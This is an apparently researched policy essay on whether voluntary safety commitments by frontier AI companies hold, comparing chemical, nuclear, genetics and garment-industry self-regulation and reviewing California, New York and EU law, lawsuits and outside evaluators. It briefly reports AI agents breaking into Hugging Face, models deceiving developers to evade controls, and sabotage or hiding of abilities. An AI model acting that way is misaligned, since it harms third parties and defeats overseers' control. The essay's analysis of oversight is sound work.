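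One option under debate is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Anthropic objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out by unreleased models, supports this. The power to stop a launch is of little use if the danger begins when employees start using a model. Whether to treat internal deployments like external ones may now be one of the most important decisions, but experts in 2023 gave the practice only moderate support, an average of 1.0 compared with 1.39 across all 50 practices.

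### Can a few safety-minded employees steer a company?

Many researchers who fear advanced AI work at the companies building it because they hope to influence how it is built. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, defended a modest version of this hope in *Ten People on the Inside* (2025). He imagined a company that doesn't much care about the danger but employs about ten people who do. They couldn't make the company slow down, but they could install safeguards that needed few resources and collect evidence of misbehaviour, as long as they didn't get in their colleagues' way. The norm on written reasoning fits this picture well because a few dozen specialists wrote it down, it places little burden on their employers, and some of the specialists were in a position to apply it.

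Critics answer that safety-minded employees have less influence on the company than it has on them. Their pay depends on its success, their presence reassures the public, and their research can speed up the products they worry about. Safety researchers, including Jan Leike, helped develop the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI to work on safety and left in 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. If people like him leave while those more comfortable with the company's direction stay, its safety staff will gradually become less willing to object.

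OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 supports the critics. The board, which had formal control over the company, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. The episode showed that a few people with the legal power to overrule a chief executive can fail if nearly everyone else in the company sides with him. However, the dispute was not about a dangerous model, and many employees had a lucrative share sale to lose.

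Both views can be right about different decisions. A few specialists can decide how a company trains and monitors its models if their colleagues don't strongly object. They are much less likely to stop a product that the company depends on for revenue, unless many other employees or someone with legal authority supports them.

Agreement across companies helps employees who object to penalising a model's written reasoning. Google reported doing this by accident, so a manager who proposes it now has to explain why the company should do it deliberately. An engineer who thinks a finished model is too dangerous to release can't make a similar argument, because the companies have never agreed on a test result that would make all of them stop.

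## Did voluntary self-regulation work in other industries?

Voluntary self-regulation seems to have worked well in American nuclear power, where every operator accepted inspection by its peers and a government agency could close a plant. The American chemical industry's programme had neither feature, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Geneticists kept to a moratorium on risky experiments for seven months without enforcement. In Bangladesh, clothing brands got dangerous factories repaired under two rival agreements, only one of which let trade unions take a brand to arbitration.

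### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered, because most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

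The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and reported on its own progress once a year. The Seoul signatories later chose their own thresholds in the same way. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but had never done so by 2000.

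King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of the companies were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and type.

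Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that membership could hide poor performance, because outsiders couldn't easily tell a careful member from a careless one. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself over time, but that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. After the programme began, non-members' annual cuts in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2.

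The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme hadn't caused.

Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are the most likely to join, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for factors that would push a company to join without directly affecting the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the paper gives an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana.

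Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The exact figure is uncertain, since an earlier version of the study, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found an increase of 7–9% in some analyses and no clear effect in others. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

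The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. Self-regulation probably worked better for accidents because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, AI companies may cooperate well on preventing the accidents that would hurt them most, such as the theft of a model, and less well on dangers that fall mainly on other people.

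The industry said it had fixed the programme's weaknesses. A spokesman for the trade association told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

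These two results are a warning for the White House accord, which relies heavily on outside auditors. The chemical industry's certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, but a company can have one and still pollute. The accord's auditors could make the same mistake by checking whether an AI company has an internal safety team but not whether that team has ever stopped anything.

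### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes an industry in which each company had worked in isolation until the accident showed that the worst operator could ruin them all.

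The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report.

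INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others immediately. A site with a 5 had to shut down, but none had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

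The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, also charged sites with high grades less and expected its members to belong to INPO. The federal Price-Anderson Act makes all reactor operators contribute if one accident causes more harm than the responsible company's insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who thinks highly of INPO, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the industry's quick response. But in 1979 the law limited each contribution to $5 million per reactor, so operators probably had more to fear from the government closing their plants.

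INPO's authority and its limits both became clear at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner's response didn't satisfy it. The plant closed only when the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down in 1987. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

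People disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) argues that federal authority and penalties matter less than the involvement of chief executives and harsh but private criticism from peers. One power company's chairman said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about his coal plants. King and Lenox instead emphasise the regulator, using Rees's description of it as a "gorilla in the closet". Private criticism seems to be enough for an executive who cares what his peers think, but Peach Bottom's owner held out against it for more than two years, which suggests that INPO needed both.

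American plants did become much safer. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply, and workers were exposed to less radiation. However, it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident. Companies also had a financial reason to run their plants well, because plants earn more when they don't break down. The evidence for INPO is therefore more favourable than that on Responsible Care, but less rigorous. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

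INPO still operates in much the same way. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports that it has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, and that it expected to borrow 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. It keeps its reports confidential so that plant workers will speak frankly, but if it learns that a company has broken federal rules, it makes sure the regulator finds out. It can also suspend a member that refuses to fix a serious problem.

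### The moratorium on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might create new diseases by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from cancer-causing viruses. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

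The moratorium was "universally observed", according to Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but few groups could do the experiments, they mostly knew each other, and a violator would have wanted to publish the results.

Scientists had several reasons to comply with the request. It came from the people who most wanted to do the research, so it was hard to dismiss as an attack on science. It covered only certain experiments and lasted only until a conference already being planned. Many of the laboratories also depended on public money. Berg adds that the participants at Asilomar preferred writing the rules themselves to leaving them to others.

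The 2023 pause letter asked AI companies to stop for about as long as the geneticists did, and none stopped. The 2026 letter from AI company employees looks more like Berg's, because its signatories do the work they are worried about. But they asked for the option of slowing down later, whereas Berg and his colleagues asked for a halt and observed it themselves.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes from the start. Two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the basic gene-cloning technique, and Stanford University applied to patent it in November 1974, during the moratorium. Applying for a patent didn't require anyone to do a forbidden experiment, but self-restraint came under more strain once laboratories were competing to develop a product. In 1977 *Science*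 reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work.

Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar model would work for today's controversies, partly because economic self-interest often affects them. The moratorium shows only that a small profession can stop for a few months when it doesn't yet know how great the danger is. It doesn't show that self-restraint prevents disasters, because the danger turned out to be very small. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health.

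### The Accord and the Alliance in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Inspectors working for Western brands had checked working conditions in factories there, but not whether the building was structurally sound.

Unions had already proposed a binding safety agreement that would take effect once four brands had signed. By late 2012 only two had, the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo. The brands' situation resembled the assurance game, in which each player is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to. The Rana Plaza collapse changed what the brands expected of each other, and within about a month, about 40 of them signed a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

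The Accord was a contract between brands and two international union federations. Brands had to make their suppliers accept independent inspections and carry out repairs. They also had to help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it didn't meet its obligations. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands in The Hague, and both settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

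Walmart, Gap and other North American companies objected to the Accord's legal risk and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. It had 29 members at most and covered roughly 700 factories. Like the Accord, it hired qualified engineers, published their findings and cut off factories that wouldn't make repairs. But unions were not parties to the Alliance's agreement and couldn't take member companies to arbitration.

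By their own figures, the two programmes did about equally well. When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs. The Accord reported about 90% at around the same time. This doesn't prove that legal force was useless, because the Accord covered more than twice as many factories, many factories supplied members of both, and the Alliance's figure excluded the factories it had cut off. The Alliance might also have done less if the Accord hadn't set a standard for comparison.

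The economist Laura Boudreau ran an unusually rigorous experiment with the Alliance, published in Econometrica in 2024. She randomly chose which of 84 factories the Alliance's members would press to follow a Bangladeshi law on safety committees. The pressure increased compliance and slightly improved several measures of safety. Buyers can therefore change suppliers' behaviour without a binding contract among themselves, at least when they have a specific law to enforce and can take their orders elsewhere.

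The Accord, the binding agreement, has lasted longer. Brands and unions renewed it in 2021 and later extended it to Pakistan, while the Alliance's members moved to a looser successor. The unions had a right to insist on the Accord's terms after public attention faded, and nobody outside the Alliance had a similar right.

### Which conditions mattered?

| | Cost of one member's accident to the others | Inspectors | Penalties | Participants | Legal force behind it |
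|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | reputation | none | expulsion, never used by 2000 | 130–160 companies | none for its codes |
| INPO | reputation, insurance, liability | experts, many from other plants | higher premiums, suspension | 22–26 companies | regulator could close a plant |
| Gene-splicing moratorium | reputation, tighter rules | none | disapproval, perhaps lost funding | a small number of laboratories | governments could impose rules |
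| Bangladesh Accord | reputation | independent engineers | arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | over 200 brands | binding contract |
| Bangladesh Alliance | reputation | independent engineers | lost orders for factories | up to 29 brands | none that unions could use |

All five efforts began because people in an industry or profession feared that one member's mistake would hurt everyone. That fear is enough to start a programme but, as the chemical industry shows, not to make it work. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to let the others do the work. Andrew King concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from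 campaigners or the threat of law, assess compliance impartially, and have a forum for revising their rules.

Having few participants helps, but the Accord succeeded with over 200 brands because it had inspectors and penalties. The moratorium had neither, but its participants committed to much less.

### How does frontier AI compare?

AI companies have some reason to fear each other's accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, every frontier developer faced questions about its own models. But unlike nuclear operators, AI companies don't have to help pay for a rival's accident. They may even gain from one, because a customer who loses trust in ChatGPT can switch to Claude within minutes. After Three Mile Island, other nuclear companies couldn't win over the damaged plant's customers, because each company mostly had a local monopoly. A shared insurance pool with premiums based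 on inspections would bring AI companies closer to the nuclear industry's arrangement, though no pool could cover the worst disasters that AI researchers fear.

Frontier developers employ plenty of people who could judge a rival's safety work, but letting them in would be much harder. An engineer from one nuclear plant who spends two weeks at another learns little that would help take its customers, but a Google researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn how to build a better model. The oil spill commission had a similar worry about drilling companies, which also have secret technology and feared antitrust claims. Embedded evaluators with no ties to a competitor would avoid this problem, but INPO's experience suggests they would need salaries close to the industry's.

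Inspectors also need something to measure. Chemists can weigh emissions, engineers can calculate what a column will carry, and nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns. AI companies have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic has found that even its tests for narrower dangers give ambiguous results. A grade from 1 to 5 would depend far more on opinion, and an executive with a bad grade could more easily dispute it. Inspectors could still count break-ins, faulty training environments and the days a company takes to fix a known flaw. These resemble near misses at a nuclear plant more than meltdowns, but INPO also watches closely for early signs of decline.

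INPO's two-year inspection cycle wouldn't suit AI either. A reactor changes little in that time, but AI companies may release several generations of models.

The White House accord sets no penalties. In Bangladesh the penalties worked because the brands bought the factories' clothes and could stop buying them. The closest equivalent in AI would be large customers, such as banks, hospitals and governments, refusing to buy models from developers that fail an inspection. Nvidia could in principle withhold chips from those developers, but it would lose sales and might face an antitrust claim.

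AI best meets the condition on the number of companies, since five frontier developers signed the accord, fewer than in any of the other cases. But none of the five is foreign, and customers in most countries can use Chinese models. American nuclear companies never had to worry that a cautious operator would lose its customers to a reactor in China. Cooperation with Chinese companies may still be possible. Two of them belong to the regional centre that INPO runs for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants. But INPO says that American export controls have recently limited what it can share, and they would probably restrict a similar arrangement for AI much more.

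Caution would also be more expensive for an AI company. A nuclear plant earns money by running steadily for decades, so safety and profit often require the same things. The geneticists gave up a few months of academic work, but a frontier developer that stopped for as long might lose its best chance to lead an industry worth trillions of dollars. Self-regulation in AI is therefore most likely to work where safety also improves the product or protects the company, and least likely to produce a long pause.

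AI companies can't count on a regulator like the one behind INPO either. No federal agency licenses frontier models, and the White House has told AI companies to police themselves. If the industry's inspectors found a developer as careless as the owner of Peach Bottom, they could report it to the other chief executives, but no federal agency has clear power to shut down its models. Voluntary oversight without such a regulator has failed before. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when it ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis.

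## Do outside checks and laws make voluntary promises hold?

A promise binds a company more strongly when someone outside it can discover a breach and impose a serious penalty. Few outside observers of AI companies can do both. California's attorney general can sue a company for ignoring its own safety framework but sees little of what happens inside the company. Outside evaluators at Anthropic see much more, but they can't fine the company or stop a release.

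### What California requires

Since January 2026 California has made following a safety framework a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. It must also:

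- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, with summaries of the risk assessments and of any part outsiders played in them;
- publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
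- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

The framework must explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Agreement among researchers at rival companies therefore has a small legal effect. It is small because a company can comply by describing its approach without adopting any particular practice.

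The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers also need an anonymous channel for complaints and must send monthly updates to the person who complained. These rules fill some of the gaps in companies' own policies. They don't protect someone who goes to the press, and an engineer with no safety duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

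Only the attorney general can sue a company for ignoring its framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher criticised that maximum in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, when Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 were stronger. An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes a version that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the audits, so the law doesn't require routine outside checks on whether a company follows its framework.

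They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without physically hurting anyone, so the break-in may not have been a "critical safety incident" under the law. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

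### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and made it the first of its models to be rated High in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

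OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it needed those safeguards only if a model with High hacking ability could also work alone for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its staff's judgement that the model could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy of this kind. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

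OpenAI applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent in 2025 even though it lacked definitive evidence of danger, but this time, when it lacked definitive evidence about autonomy, it did not apply them.

The critics' reading of the text seems more convincing. Gallagher reports that both Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler found the wording clear, and OpenAI could have amended an ambiguous sentence before the release. But nobody with authority has publicly settled the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

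A dispute with Google that month was about what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new tests after a material increase in performance. An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model applied, then added that it had run more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, customers used a frontier model for a week before Google published a report on it.

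### Does the law reward vague policies?

Requiring a company to follow its own policy gives it a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Anthropic's response to the law supports this objection. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's more detailed promises therefore stayed voluntary. The compliance document includes a changelog of four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

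xAI's record points the same way. In August 2025, a week after publishing its 50% limit on dishonesty, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a programming model. SB 53 was not yet in force. Once it was, a similar release could have led to a penalty. The law may have had nothing to do with xAI's decision to drop the limit in June 2026, but the decision did remove the clause that would have been easiest to enforce.

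SB 53 doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework. The company must justify a material change but doesn't have to list everything it altered, which is how so many changes can go unannounced. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change.

SB 53 is harder to avoid than these cases suggest, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could probably break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating the law, but it would risk a violation if it claimed to be keeping that promise. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, has argued that the lack of detailed standards is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good ones. Gallagher mostly agrees about legislators but doesn't want the companies to write the standards either.

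Strict promises also have a drawback. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Legal penalties would add to this pressure, so a strict rule is safer if someone other than the company runs or checks the tests.

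### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, so it too will require companies to write and follow their own frameworks.

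The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell the most capable models there. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, but companies that don't sign it must still obey the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories of the safety chapter send their frameworks, and every update, to the EU's AI Office. They generally have independent evaluators test their models. They also agree not to proceed with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. Each company still defines "acceptable", but that commitment is much closer to a duty to hold back a dangerous model than anything in California's law.

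| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | due January 2027 | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Duty to hold back a model | only if the company's framework includes one | only if the company's framework includes one | for signatories, if they judge the risk unacceptable |
| Outside testing | company describes its approach | company describes its approach | generally required of signatories |
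| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The European Commission can also examine a model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. It has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how firmly it will use them.

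### Suing companies for deception

American consumer-protection law can also make a promise enforceable, even without a statute on AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises that the company had written itself, much as AI companies write their own frameworks. Facebook accepted an order to stop, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

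FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force in charge of the White House accord. Stan reports that Ferguson attended the December meeting where the companies agreed to the accord's deadlines. He therefore knows what they promised, but the pledges remain voluntary.

States have been more active. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Florida first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging deception* (Whitford, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI violated the state's law on deceptive practices, with a focus on harm to children. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

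After the attack on Hugging Face, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records, including any complaints about safeguards, and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. OpenAI's framework depends on tests of hacking ability to find out whether a model is dangerous. Officials who apply a general law to an accident may therefore ask a company to stop work it promised to do.

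California opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). In mid-November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

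Lawsuits like this can bring out internal emails and test records that no framework law requires a company to publish. Those records would help show whether a company follows its policies. But deception law shares SB 53's weakness, because a company can lower its risk of breaking either law by promising less. For example, a developer that openly admits it skipped a test has not deceived anyone.

### Government tests and embedded evaluators

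Governments also test models with the companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported a year later that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and did not have to be forced, since the repair took little work and improved the product.

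Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for the government to review the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models. The director of the National Security Agency leads the decision on which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who approved of the voluntary approach, feared that so much discretion could let officials "weaponize" the process against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic. Officials have since kept the details of their evaluation framework secret, so the public can't tell what passing a review means.

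Unlike a government tester who receives a finished model, embedded evaluators could find out whether staff skipped a test or managers set a launch date before seeing the results. But Anthropic admits them by choice, and how much they influence people outside the company depends on what they can publish.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how an evaluator's view can differ from the public's. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason for confidence weakens as the models become more capable. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the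 methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

The public could read METR's conclusions and a redacted version of the evidence. The examples Anthropic withheld made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A month later, when METR estimated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement. METR could still publish an unfavourable verdict that officials and investors can quote, but it had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

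The auditors that companies are due to hire under the White House accord may have less public influence because they report to a committee of the company's own board. If they publish nothing, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not whether the company passed.

### A standards body for frontier models

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a testing body that grew out of his proposal.

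FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, so expulsion can end a firm's business. FINRA is itself supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A body founded by three AI companies would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision unless Congress provided them. Without compulsory membership, a developer that failed a test could leave.

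Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need other tools to change how companies behave: common measurement standards, channels for telling affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including three or four from China, test each other's models before release. Competitors have a strong motive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them.

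### Should safety promises remain voluntary?

A company can replace a bad test within weeks, but Congress may take years to change a law. This is partly why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic later had trouble with its biology tests, which supports his point. If legislators had written its 2023 thresholds into law, companies might now have to rely on tests that are no longer very informative.

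Competition with China is the administration's main argument. Trump declined to sign an earlier version of his June order because he didn't want to endanger America's lead. Mowshowitz endorses Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chips, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The disagreement matters more for some precautions than for others, because a lead of a few months would allow a 30-day review but not a year-long pause.

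Binding rules also give officials power they may abuse. A government that can block a model could punish a company it dislikes, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives real grounds for this worry.

Amodei now wants the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these dangers, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Anthropic already does some of what he proposes, so the rules might burden its rivals more, but it would also lose the freedom to rewrite the rules it follows.

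Unlike a voluntary promise, a binding rule applies even to the least cautious company. In the assurance game, a developer waits only if it trusts its rivals to wait. A law that officials enforce against all developers makes that trust much less necessary, at least within one country.

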